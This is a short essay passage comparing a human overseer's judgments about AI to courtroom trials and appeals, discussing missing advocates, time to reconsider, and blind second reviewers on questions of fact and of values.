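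Someone accused of a crime has a lawyer and a strong reason to contradict the prosecution. But an overseer's verdict may affect AI systems that cannot complain, or people who have not been born. She would have to appoint advocates for them, and could only guess what they would want their advocates to say.

An overseer may have more time than a court, which has to reach a decision while witnesses are still alive and the defendant is waiting. She may be able to seal her notes, put a question aside for a year, and then start again from different sources to see whether she reaches the same verdict.

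An appeal, by contrast, brings in judges who did not reach the first verdict and have no need to defend it. An overseer could similarly ask a second person to review the same arguments without knowing her decision. If the question is factual and the two disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake, and they can look for it. If the question is about values, and the AI is supposed to serve what this particular overseer would approve of, the second person may simply have different values. The disagreement would give the overseer a reason to reexamine the arguments, but no higher authority could tell her which of them was right.
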